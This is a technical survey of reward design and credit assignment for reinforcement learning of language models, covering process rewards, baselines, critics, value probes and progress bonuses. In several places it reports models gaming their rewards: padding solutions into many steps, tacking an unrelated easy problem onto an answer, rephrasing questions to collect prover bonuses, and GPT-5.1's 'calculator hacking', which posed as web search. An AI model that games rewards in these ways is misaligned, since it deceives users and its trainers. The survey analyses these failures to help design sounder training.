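The model learned to split its work into ever smaller steps. After 80 updates, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, but after 270 it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, with separate steps for restating the notation and simplifying trivial expressions. Splitting increases the reward because additional correct steps raise the average step score. With one wrong step in five, the average is 0.80. If the model splits each of the four correct steps into four, the average rises to 0.94 and the reward by about 0.06, although the mistake is still there. Under GRPO, a difference that small can dominate the update when every response in a group gets the same verdict. This design was the least accurate of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

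Another design led the model to do the opposite and put every solution into one step when there was no penalty to prevent it. The design gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the response, and normalised these rewards over all the steps in the group. It then credited each step with the normalised rewards from that point on.

For example, suppose one response has a single correct step, which earns 1, and another has ten correct steps, which earn 0.1 each. The mean over all eleven steps is about 0.18, so the single step is 0.82 above the mean and each of the ten is 0.08 below it. The first of the ten steps gets the sum of all ten differences, which is −0.82 before division by the standard deviation. Both responses are correct, but the update favours the one-step response and discourages the other. Putting the whole response into one step also hid errors, because the process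 reward model typically marked the start of the long step as correct.

Another design, Selective Advantage, gave no separate reward for steps. It calculated an advantage from the verdict, then set it to zero for correct steps in failed responses and for incorrect steps in successful ones. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, the highest of the four designs, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But when Rahman and colleagues left out a penalty on the number of steps, the model again wrote longer and longer solutions. The process reward model found few errors in very long responses, so almost every step kept its advantage.

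The model could exploit even the verdict alone. At first, it could keep writing after its answer, and it learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a problem about walking speeds whose correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by a number. The process reward model gave the response full marks. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

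Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a strict format rule that allowed one final answer and no text after it. With the rule in place, training on the verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on reference answers. A learned judge can therefore be a good source of reward, but in these experiments training succeeded or failed depending on small details of the format and the arithmetic.

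### Paying only when the outcome is correct

Where a reliable checker exists, a designer can withhold the bonus from every failed attempt. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this for programming, with a method first called Posterior-GRPO. A reward model reads the reasoning that precedes the program and gives it a score q between 0 and 1. The full reward is

format + R + R · q,

where the format reward is 0 or 1 and R is 1 only if the program passes every test. In the right format, a failed program earns 1 and a working one earns between 2 and 3.

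Fan and colleagues compared this gate with adding q to every reward. Under addition, a failed program with perfectly scored reasoning gets a reward of 2, the same as a working program with the lowest reasoning score. The reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 updates, while coding accuracy stalled. They also tried multiplying q by the share of tests passed, which gives a partly working program part of the bonus. This did better than addition but worse than the strict gate.

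With the gate, average accuracy on coding benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for training on format and outcome alone. Responses on one benchmark were also 23.4% shorter on average. On a test set of paired explanations, the scorer picked the better one only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gate limits the effect of the scorer's errors, because bad reasoning can get the bonus only when the program works.

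Multiplying by R still gives only a partial guarantee, as it did for the thinking reward of Zhang and colleagues. The policy that maximizes their reward keeps at least 80% of the highest achievable accuracy. Here, q can double what a working program earns on top of the format reward, so even if the format is always right, the best policy is guaranteed to keep only half of the highest achievable accuracy. A smaller weight on q would raise this minimum.

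The gate also removes all feedback on the reasoning in failed attempts. Fan and colleagues note that a program based on a sound plan can fail because it lacks an import, a line that loads a library. The plan then earns no more reward than nonsense would. Like LexiHorizon's gated search bonus, this gated bonus can't help on problems that the model never solves.

A designer can recover some signal from failures by basing the reward on something harder to exploit, such as the result of compiling and running the program. Fan and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for a program that crashes and −1 for one that doesn't compile. After 400 updates, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 24.1% with this reward, 25.3% with the gated bonus and 27.1% with both. Compared with the gated bonus alone, the combination raised accuracy on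 easy problems from 65.9% to 75.6% but lowered it on hard ones from 9.7% to 6.9%, which is no better than before training. Grading the failures therefore did not make the hard problems learnable in this experiment.

### An accidental bonus in a deployed model

A reward for an intermediate event can also enter training by mistake. OpenAI's post on production evaluations, which test models on real user conversations, reports that a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. As with a deliberate bonus for tool calls, the model could earn the reward without finding anything useful.

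OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the behaviour "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked across its GPT-5-series reasoning models. It also misled users, who could mistake a calculation for a web search.

OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model before release and checks the responses for unfamiliar problems. The company found that this check would have caught calculator hacking in advance. The GPT-5.4 system card, which reports OpenAI's safety tests, includes a test for whether the model uses the calculator to avoid citations.

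The behaviour persisted after GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, compared with the 1.7 per 100,000 its simulation had predicted. The paper attributes most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

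## Value estimates as a way to assign credit

A training algorithm can also distinguish useful steps from useless ones by crediting each step with how much it changes the estimated value, or chance of success. The outcome reward remains the only reward. A poor estimate can still slow training, and in some algorithms it can temporarily move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why a baseline adds no new goal

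Suppose the algorithm subtracts a number b(s) from the return before using it as the multiplier for a step taken in state s. The number may depend on s in any way, but not on the step chosen there. On average, the subtraction changes the update by −b(s) times

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π. The last holds because the probabilities of all possible steps sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may depend on everything that happened before the step.

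In the toy task, the agent starts by searching with probability 2/3 and answering with probability 1/3. Take the log-odds of searching as the only parameter. The gradient of the log-probability is then +1/3 for a search and −2/3 for an answer, and the average update is

2/3 · 1/3 · (0.75 − b) − 1/3 · 2/3 · (0.60 − b) = 2/9 · 0.15 = 0.033.

The baseline b cancels out, so it does not change the average push towards searching, even when it makes both average multipliers negative. With the true value, b = 0.70, the average multipliers are the advantages, +0.05 for searching and −0.10 for answering. With b = 5, they are −4.25 and −4.40.

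The choice of b changes how noisy the update is. The variance of a single attempt's update is 0.050 at b = 0.70 and 0.143 at b = 0, so a critic that wrongly predicts certain failure requires nearly three times as many attempts for an equally reliable update. At b = 5, training requires 85 times as many. The best baseline is 0.65, but it would reduce the variance by only about 1% compared with the true value.

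The advantages change as the agent learns. After the agent has learned to search exactly once every time, the value is 0.80 both before and after the search, so its steps earn no further credit. A bonus of 0.10 per search would still reward a second and third search until the designer removed it.

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the chosen step. Suppose the baseline is 0.75 when the agent searches and 0.60 when it answers. Both multipliers then average zero, and the agent doesn't learn whether searching or answering is better.

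The proof also covers only the plain policy-gradient update. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and its limit on how far a token's probability may move depends on the sign of the advantage. A bad baseline can flip that sign and change which tokens reach the limit. This can distort the later updates from a batch, but it adds no new reward for the policy to collect.

### When a prediction replaces the return

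Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO uses, can go further than subtracting a baseline. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step,

δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for step t and V̂ is the critic's prediction, set to zero once the response is finished. Without discounting, the estimated advantage is

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1 the predictions telescope and leave R − V̂(s_t), the return minus a baseline. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains.

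With an accurate critic, a low λ removes a lot of noise. In the toy task at λ = 0, the first search always gets 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05. At λ = 1, it gets +0.30 if the final answer is right and −0.70 if it is wrong. At λ = 0, only the answering step's credit depends on whether the answer is right. After one search, that step gets +0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one.

The difficulty is that V̂(s_{t+1}) depends on the step just taken, so the baseline proof doesn't cover it. Write e(s) for the critic's error in state s. The average credit for a step is then its true advantage plus

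−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) · [e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + …],

averaged over what follows. The term −e(s_t) is harmless because it is the same for every step available at s_t. The rest is bias, and it disappears if λ = 1 or if the critic is right.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.15 too high at every point before the episode ends. It predicts 0.90 instead of 0.75 after one search, and 0.85 instead of 0.70 after two or three. The table shows the average credit for the agent's two options after one search.

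| λ | Stop and answer | Search again | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

When the critic overestimates values, the update at λ = 0 favours searching again, because an answer is scored by the actual reward while another search is still scored by the critic's estimate. The overestimate has the same effect as a bonus for continuing to search.

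However, training the critic reduces this error. Attempts that reach this point succeed 75% of the time, so a prediction of 0.75 minimizes the squared error. As the prediction falls from 0.90 towards 0.75 and the other predictions also improve, the advantage of stopping returns to +0.10 at every λ. A bonus per search isn't a prediction, so more data can't correct it. In practice, some bias remains in the critic because the policy keeps changing and the critic's predictions lag slightly behind. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can make an algorithm converge to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

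In experiments with simulated robots, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 was too biased. But the walking robots received a reward at every time step. A language model scored only at the end depends much more on its critic. At λ = 0.95 per token, the estimate extends about 20 tokens ahead, so the final reward contributes almost nothing directly to the estimate for a token written 1,000 tokens earlier.

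Schulman and colleagues also calculate the advantages before they update the critic on the same batch. If they updated the critic first, it could fit the outcomes exactly, in which case every δ_t could be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### The same estimator as reward shaping

Schulman and colleagues also interpret their estimator as potential-based shaping. If the potential Φ is the critic's prediction V̂, the shaped reward for each step is δ_t. Setting the prediction to zero at the end of a response meets the end condition of the shaping theorem. At λ = 1, the potential is just a baseline. With λ below 1, the estimator adds up the shaped rewards but gives less weight to later ones.

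Such a cut-off is safe if V̂ is the true value. The shaped rewards after the current step then average zero whatever that step was, so the step's whole effect appears in its immediate shaped reward. Giving later rewards less weight removes noise without losing information. In the toy task, the first search earns +0.05 immediately. The next decision earns +0.05 for stopping or −0.05 for searching on, with equal probability, so its average reward is zero.

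A poor potential's mistakes cancel only if those later rewards are counted. With the designer's mistaken potentials, crediting each step only with its own shaped reward taught the toy agent to answer at once. When the potentials are the true values, the same rule correctly gives −0.10 for answering and +0.05 for searching. An algorithm that counts less than the full return therefore needs a potential close to the value, and PPO's critic learns one from outcomes rather than from a designer's guess.

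### Critics and fresh attempts

A value estimate can be "internal" in two senses. The training algorithm may compute it from a critic or from extra attempts, without an outside judge. Or software may read it from the policy's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

VinePPO, a method from 2024, estimates values without training a critic. It has the policy finish a response several times from each of several points inside it, and uses the average outcome from each point as that point's value. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. *OPPO* criticises such methods for requiring orders of magnitude more inference. In the toy task, each point would need about 640 fresh attempts for the gap between values of 0.70 and 0.75 to be twice its standard error. A training run can use far fewer per point, because the noise also averages out over many updates.

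Fresh attempts are also useful for checking critics. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary PPO critic's predictions with estimates from fresh attempts at fixed points in mathematical reasoning. The critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint evaluated and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the model incorrectly wrote that an equation had only one solution. The chance of success dropped by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

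Their remedy changes what the critic outputs. An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The TPPO critic produces one increment per token, and the software adds these up and converts the sum into a probability. The design follows from Bayes' rule, which for a fixed policy gives

log-odds of V(s_{t+1}) − log-odds of V(s_t) = log [P(a_t | s_t, success) / P(a_t | s_t, failure)].

In the toy task, 71% of the starting policy's successful attempts include a search, compared with 56% of its failed ones, a ratio of 1.29. Multiplying the initial odds of success, 7 to 3, by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 1. That is a probability of 0.75, which is the value after a search.

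Wang and colleagues train this critic on the same final outcomes as an ordinary one, with no extra attempts or labels for individual steps, but the method still requires a second network. Its overall mathematics scores were higher than PPO's by 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

In a controlled comparison with a fixed policy and the same loss function, the new design only slightly increased the share of changes whose direction it predicted correctly, from 50.7% to 52.7%. For changes that were clearer relative to sampling noise, the share rose from 51.1% to 53.9%. These results are still close to guessing, so better tracking of individual steps may not explain the whole gain. More accurate predictions of the overall chance of success would also make the updates less noisy.

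In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the critic and add other attempts at the same prompt, with their rewards, to its input alongside the unfinished response. The average of those rewards indicates the value at the start of the response. The critic can also compare the unfinished response with the other attempts to judge whether its approach tends to work. The policy is not given the other attempts or their rewards during training, so it doesn't need them afterward.

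For the baseline proof to hold here too, any extra input to the critic must be independent of the next step, given the text so far. Other attempts at the prompt meet this condition, but the rest of the same response doesn't. Manvi and colleagues tested a critic that was given the whole response and its reward. Its training error fell to zero because it could copy the outcome, but on new responses its token-by-token predictions were uncorrelated with those of the proper critic. Subtracting a copied outcome from the actual outcome would also leave no training signal, because the difference would be zero.

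They train the critic in advance on stored groups of attempts, using each attempt's final reward as the target at every token. This requires a large critic with a long input, and several attempts per prompt. They report that the critic's predictions improved as it was given more attempts, and that the policy then improved faster from a small amount of new data. In one of their examples, the critic penalises a mistake in a response that still reaches the right answer, which a single score for the whole response can't do.

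Manvi and colleagues prove that additional attempts never increase the expected prediction error, assuming that value is a linear function of known features with Gaussian noise. They offer this result as intuition, not as a guarantee for real critics. Their method also relies less on observed outcomes when it estimates advantages, so any systematic error in the critic matters more than it would if the critic served only as a baseline.

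### Reading the value from hidden states

The policy network may already contain much of what a critic has to learn. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict the average reward for a prompt. The inputs are the policy's hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. The policy has already computed all of these, so the probe adds almost nothing to the resources needed for training, whereas a full-size critic roughly doubles them.

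The probe's inputs include the finished reasoning, so its prediction for a response would not be a valid baseline for that same response. Choi and colleagues therefore sample two responses to each prompt and calculate the baseline for each from the other. They also train the probe to predict the reward of one response from the features of the other, so it learns how hard the prompt is for the policy rather than whether a particular answer is right.

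Two responses per prompt is far fewer than GRPO usually needs, and that has a benefit of its own. For a fixed total of B responses, with m per prompt and a fixed baseline, Choi and colleagues show that

variance of the update = (variance within prompts + m · variance between prompts) / B.

A smaller m makes the updates less noisy because the batch covers more prompts. Measured updates were noisier with eight responses per prompt than with one, especially when the prompts came from several fields.

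The probe often predicted average rewards better than a separately trained critic, although that critic was given only the prompt. In training on six kinds of task with equal computing budgets, the method beat DAPO and had less noisy updates. The probe reduces the compute needed for a baseline, but every token in a response still gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which steps helped.

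Other probes do follow the value through a response, but their developers use them for different purposes. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains a two-layer network of about 10,000 parameters to predict the final outcome from the hidden states at every token. When the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, the model stops and gives no answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it was allowed to abandon 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

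This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about the value before a response is finished. A probe that reads only the text so far would also be a valid baseline during training. But Davidov and colleagues don't train the policy with one, so their results don't show how much it would improve credit assignment.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, look for the neurons (individual numbers in a hidden state) that contain this information. They train a probe to make predictions that agree from one step to the next and finally match the outcome, then remove the inputs with the smallest weights. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough to predict success about as well as all of them. The probe could predict success moderately well even before the first token of the answer.

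In a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems, switching off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in a single layer reduced accuracy to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed accuracy. In one layer that was tested further, the damage was much greater on reasoning tasks than on factual questions.

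Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. Some of the neurons may just have unusually large activations, and a neuron can be essential for reasoning without representing value. They also trained a probe to predict how value changes from one paragraph to the next. Producing its training labels requires starting new attempts at each paragraph break. They used the two probes to predict the model's confidence and to guide a search among possible answers, not to train the policy.

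### Rescaling the outcome advantage

Some methods keep the outcome reward and multiply its advantage by a different weight at each turn. This gives a dense signal without a bonus, but it can still change the average update. Whether that change is harmful depends on what determines the weights.

If a positive weight depends only on the state, every option available there is scaled by the same factor. The update may emphasise some decisions over others, but at each one it still favours the better option. A weight that depends on the chosen step or on the outcome has no such guarantee. Take the easy question from the toy task, which the agent gets right 90% of the time without a search and 88% with one. If it does each half the time, the value is 0.89 and the advantages are +0.01 for answering and −0.01 for searching. Now multiply the credit for searching by 1.5, but only in successful attempts.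 The average credit for a search becomes

0.88 · 0.11 · 1.5 − 0.12 · 0.89 = +0.038,

and the agent learns to search needlessly, even though nobody pays it for searching.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind for agents that search through documents. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the turns that mattered most. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets a weight of 1.5. The weight rises to 2.5 if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and falls to 1 if both successful and failed attempts cite one. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a weight that starts at 1.5 and declines to 1 over training if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn. Other turns generally keep a weight of 1.

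These comparisons reduce the problem in the easy-question example, because a search that also appears in failed attempts loses its extra credit. The method needs no critic, outside judge or extra attempts. It does change the reward in one way, by setting it to zero for any attempt with an invalid citation.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long searches. The table gives accuracy on 83 test questions.

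| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Summaries, equal credit for all turns | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit without comparisons between attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit without extra weight on repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because it separates the effect of credit from the effect of summaries. The gain of 8 to 10 points is large, but the test is small enough that each question is worth 1.2 points. Without the extra weight on repeated failures, the smaller model searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think it was probably over-optimising for the boost.

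All the evidence for Self-Credit is experimental. Yin and colleagues prove nothing about the average update. They assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which they acknowledge is only an approximation, since an agent can't open a document before a search has found it.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) keeps the weights much closer to 1. During training, the model scores each of its own turns twice, once with a hint about the task in its prompt and once without. If the hint makes the turn more probable, the method treats the turn as evidence of eventual success. It keeps a running estimate of the chance of success, starting from the group's success rate. It updates this estimate in log-odds after every turn and gives older evidence less weight. Turns that raise the estimate more than average get extra weight in successful attempts and less blame in failed ones. The method needs one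 additional pass through the network per attempt, but no critic or fresh attempts.

Li proves that the change in each advantage is bounded and that the advantage never changes sign. At the settings used, every weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The proof concerns individual attempts, however, and even small weights can reverse an average. On the easy question, suppose searches get a weight of 1.1 in successful attempts and 0.9 in failed ones. Their average credit is then

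0.88 · 0.11 · 1.1 − 0.12 · 0.89 · 0.9 = +0.010,

instead of −0.01. Li states that the analysis does not establish optimality or convergence. Nor does anything train the hint-based evidence against real outcomes, so if the hint favours needless searches, the error won't shrink the way a critic's error does.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, success rose from 81.2% with GRPO to 89.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 75.0% to 84.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. These gains are large for weights that differ from 1 by at most 0.1. When Li started the running estimate without the group's success rate, the larger model scored 78.9%, below plain GRPO. Chance differences between runs may therefore explain part of these results.

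*OPPO* applies the same idea to individual tokens, with the correct answer as the hint. For small updates, the credit for a token is approximately

V(1 − V) · log [P(token | correct answer shown) / P(token | not shown)],

where V is the running estimate. The factor V(1 − V) is largest when the outcome is uncertain and close to zero once it looks settled. With exact values, the credits add up to R − V(s_0). With estimated ones they miss this total, and the error grows with the length of the response.

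The method then limits extreme evidence and forces every token's advantage to have the same sign as the outcome, so the credits no longer have to add up to R − V(s_0). The sign constraint prevents a mistaken estimate from rewarding a token in a failed response, but it also prevents the update from penalising a real mistake in a response that recovers, which the critic of Manvi and colleagues can do. In tests on mathematics, science and programming, the method beat GRPO and other baselines by up to 6.0 points on one competition set, with larger gains on longer responses.

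## Value estimates paid out as rewards

Using a value estimate as a baseline does not change the objective. Some designers also use the estimate as a reward, giving a bonus on top of the outcome reward to each step that raises the estimated chance of success. This bonus resembles potential-based shaping with the estimate as the potential, but most of these methods still change the average update, because some never subtract the final estimate when the response ends and others credit each step only with the immediate change it causes.

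### Progress measured by another model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported one of the first large gains in mathematical reasoning from a bonus of this kind. They measured progress with a second policy μ, called the prover. The bonus for a step is how much that step changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer if the prover took over the response. This change is the prover's advantage, A^μ(s, a), and a network trained to predict it is called a process advantage verifier.

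Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected outcome reward after the policy π takes step a in state s and then continues as usual. The update multiplies ∇ log π(a | s) by

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where α is the weight on progress.

The obvious prover is the policy itself, but it adds nothing. With μ = π, the multiplier becomes

Q^π + αA^π = V^π + (1 + α)A^π.

V^π is a baseline, so on average the bonus multiplies the ordinary update by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

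A prover other than the policy can supply information that the policy's own results lack. Suppose the policy never solves a problem, so that Q^π is zero everywhere, while the prover solves it 20% of the time. One step of a failed response raises the prover's chance of success to 50%, and a later mistake lowers it to zero. The good step gets +0.3α and the mistake gets −0.5α, although the outcome reward alone would give neither any credit.

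This works only because each step gets credit for its immediate progress and nothing later. For text, the prover's advantage is V^μ(s_{t+1}) − V^μ(s_t), and the value of a finished response is R. Summed from step t to the end, the advantages telescope:

A^μ(s_t, a_t) + … + A^μ(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}) = R − V^μ(s_t).

An algorithm that used the full return-to-go would therefore multiply ∇ log π by (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s_t). The last term is a baseline, so the bonus would only rescale the outcome reward, whichever prover supplied it. In the failed response, the good first step would get −0.2α from the bonus, the same as any other first step in a response that failed.

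Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by summing progress over the states that the previous version of the policy visited. The gradient treats those states as fixed, so it leaves out how a step affects which states come later. The bonus can then help on unsolved problems, but the prover's weaknesses can also affect the policy.

For example, suppose the toy agent always answers after one search, and its accuracy is 80% if it searches and 60% if it answers at once. The prover is a smaller model that gets 60% right without a search but only 50% after one, because the documents confuse it. The first search then has a progress score of 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, while answering at once has an average score of 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The multipliers are 0.80 − 0.10α for searching and 0.60 for answering at once, so the update favours answering at once when α is above 2. If later progress also counted,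 the search would also receive the final answer's score of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Its total would be 0.20, and the prover's mistake would cancel because the 0.50 is added once and subtracted once.

### Which provers help

A very weak prover's advantages are close to zero because it fails from almost every state, and a very strong prover's are also small because it can recover from most mistakes. In an idealised analysis, Setlur and colleagues show that a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely among the steps the policy takes, as long as they don't contradict the policy's own advantages too much.

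They also considered provers that sample K responses from the policy and keep the best. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. When a step raises the policy's chance from 5% to 10%, the prover's chance with K = 4 rises from 19% to 34%, which makes the step's effect easier to detect. But when a step raises the policy's chance from 40% to 60%, the prover's chance with K = 32 changes by less than one in a million. When they used the scores to guide a search for answers with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

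In a toy experiment, a policy had to write a response containing a hidden sequence of tokens. Training on the outcome alone was ineffective, but training with a suitable prover reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates. The bonus helped only within a limited range of prover strengths.

Rewarding the prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, led to reward hacking. With a strong prover, the trained models only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing and so each one earned a high reward. Rewarding the change would have given each rephrasing about zero.

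In their main reinforcement learning experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The progress bonus raised test accuracy by 11% and 15% over the starting models, and by more than 7% over training on outcomes alone. Training with the bonus also matched outcome-only training with about a sixth of the samples. The better prover for both policies was a fixed 2-billion-parameter model, although both soon became stronger than it. A prover therefore doesn't have to solve problems better than the policy does, which distinguishes this method from imitating a teacher.

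### Progress between stretches of thought

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that reason at length before answering. It divides the reasoning into episodes, which usually begin where the model changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on hard problems did not rise steadily as the model added episodes. In responses with more than 40 episodes, later ones sometimes made the answer worse.

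Their bonus for episode z, written after text c, is

progress = J(μ | c, z) − J(μ | c),

where J is the chance that μ answers correctly. Here μ is the same language model, which the software tells to stop thinking and give its best answer. An episode earns the bonus if it would help the model answer now, even if the episode contains no answer itself.

The designer can give the bonus after each episode or as one sum at the end. Qu and colleagues use a single adjusted reward because it fits existing software. The sum telescopes to the chance of success after the last episode minus the chance before the first. The starting chance is a baseline, and the final chance is close to the expected outcome reward for that reasoning. Given as one sum, the bonus should therefore rank responses almost exactly as R does.

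Their training procedure also changes which responses the algorithm compares. The procedure stops a response after a random number of episodes and samples several continuations from there. Half of them answer immediately, and the rest keep thinking. Normalising the rewards across these continuations lets the model learn whether more thinking helps from that point. This comparison may account for much of the benefit.

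The bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only slightly, from 54.5% to 55.9% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 44.9% to 47.1% for another. GRPO with only the outcome reward reached 55.0% and 46.0%. Both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on the outputs of a model trained with it, so they had less room to improve. The bonus had a larger effect on length, and the models used their tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as after GRPO. Penalizing length directly lowered the first model's accuracy to 50.8%.

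### Paying for the probability of the right answer

Forced answers require extra sampling. A cheaper estimate is the probability that a language model assigns to the reference answer. The software appends that answer to the text so far and reads off the probability without generating anything. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, use this estimate to train search agents. Under their method, IGPO, turn t earns

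r_t = log p_t − log p_{t−1},

where p_t is the current policy's probability for the reference answer after the turn. The logarithm is an average over the answer's tokens, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. The last turn earns a score for word overlap with the reference answer, or a penalty for bad formatting. IGPO normalises gains and outcomes separately, then credits each turn with the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones.

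Without normalisation or discounting, the gains from turn t onward would sum to log p_end − log p_{t−1}, where p_end is the probability of the right answer after the last search. The second term is a baseline, but the first remains because nothing cancels it when the agent answers. The agent therefore learns to finish searching with a high log-probability for the right answer, as well as to answer correctly.

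These aims usually agree, but the logarithm changes how much reward each gain earns. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% earns as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. The first change provides a useful signal on hard questions, but it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a right answer.

The difference can change which search strategy is best. Suppose one strategy always leaves the probability at 50%, while another leaves it at 90% four times in five and at 1% otherwise. If the agent answers correctly with these probabilities, the second strategy is right 72% of the time. But its average log-probability is −1.01, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the information-gain bonus favours the first strategy, which is right only half the time.

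Normalisation adds an incentive that depends on the number of turns. Suppose two attempts at a prompt both fail. One makes a single search that gains 0.9, and the other makes three that gain 0.9, 0 and 0. The mean gain and the standard deviation are both 0.45, so each useful search gets +1 and each useless one gets −1. Adding each search's reward to those that follow it, without discounting, gives the first search +1 in the short attempt and −1 in the long one. The update therefore discourages both the useless searches and the good search that preceded them.

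If the first search in each attempt instead lowers the log-probability by 0.9, all the signs reverse. The two useless searches then get +2 and +1, and the update encourages padding. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they subtracted an average reward from every reasoning step. A useless turn earns nothing before normalisation, but its reward can become positive or negative afterwards, depending on whether the other turns lose or gain on average.

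*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares each gain only with gains at the same turn number in other attempts. In the example, the two first searches get no credit from the bonus because their gains are equal, and the later searches get none because there is nothing to compare them with. Chen and colleagues chose this grouping because agents at the same turn tend to have seen similar material. The average similarity was 0.62 at the same turn and 0.38 at different turns.

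They also divide the sum of n normalised gains by √n. Without this division, the sum tends to be larger for early turns than for late ones because it has more terms. Their method also allows larger policy changes on turns with high gains. Across three models, it averaged 1.75 points higher than existing reinforcement learning methods on questions that require several facts, and 1.69 points higher on simpler questions.

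### Counting only increases in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play 20 Questions. The agent has to identify a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which a larger language model answers. After every reply, the software measures the agent's belief b_t, the probability it gives the secret word. The reward for turn t in their method, ΔBelief-RL, is

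outcome + λ · max(log b_t − log b_{t−1}, 0) + penalties.

The penalties discourage bad formatting, repeated questions and long games. Each turn's reward includes the outcome of the whole game, but only that turn's own increase in belief. The algorithm then normalises the rewards for each turn number across 16 games.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only GRPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
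| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.97% | 16.54% | 24.80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.34% | 24.36% | 33.72% |

The agents trained with belief rewards also learned to ask fewer questions and repeat themselves less, and they learned this faster than agents trained on outcomes alone, although both were penalized for long games. They kept their advantage on other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with belief rewards beat the outcome-only agent by 28.5 percentage points.

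Setting negative changes to zero breaks the telescoping sum. Suppose the belief in the right word rises from 1% to 10%, falls back to 1% and rises to 10% again. The changes in its logarithm are +2.30, −2.30 and +2.30, which sum to 2.30, the same as for a single rise. With the negative change set to zero, the sum is 4.60. In principle, an agent could keep earning rewards by losing track of the answer and finding it again, as the simulated cyclist did by riding in circles.

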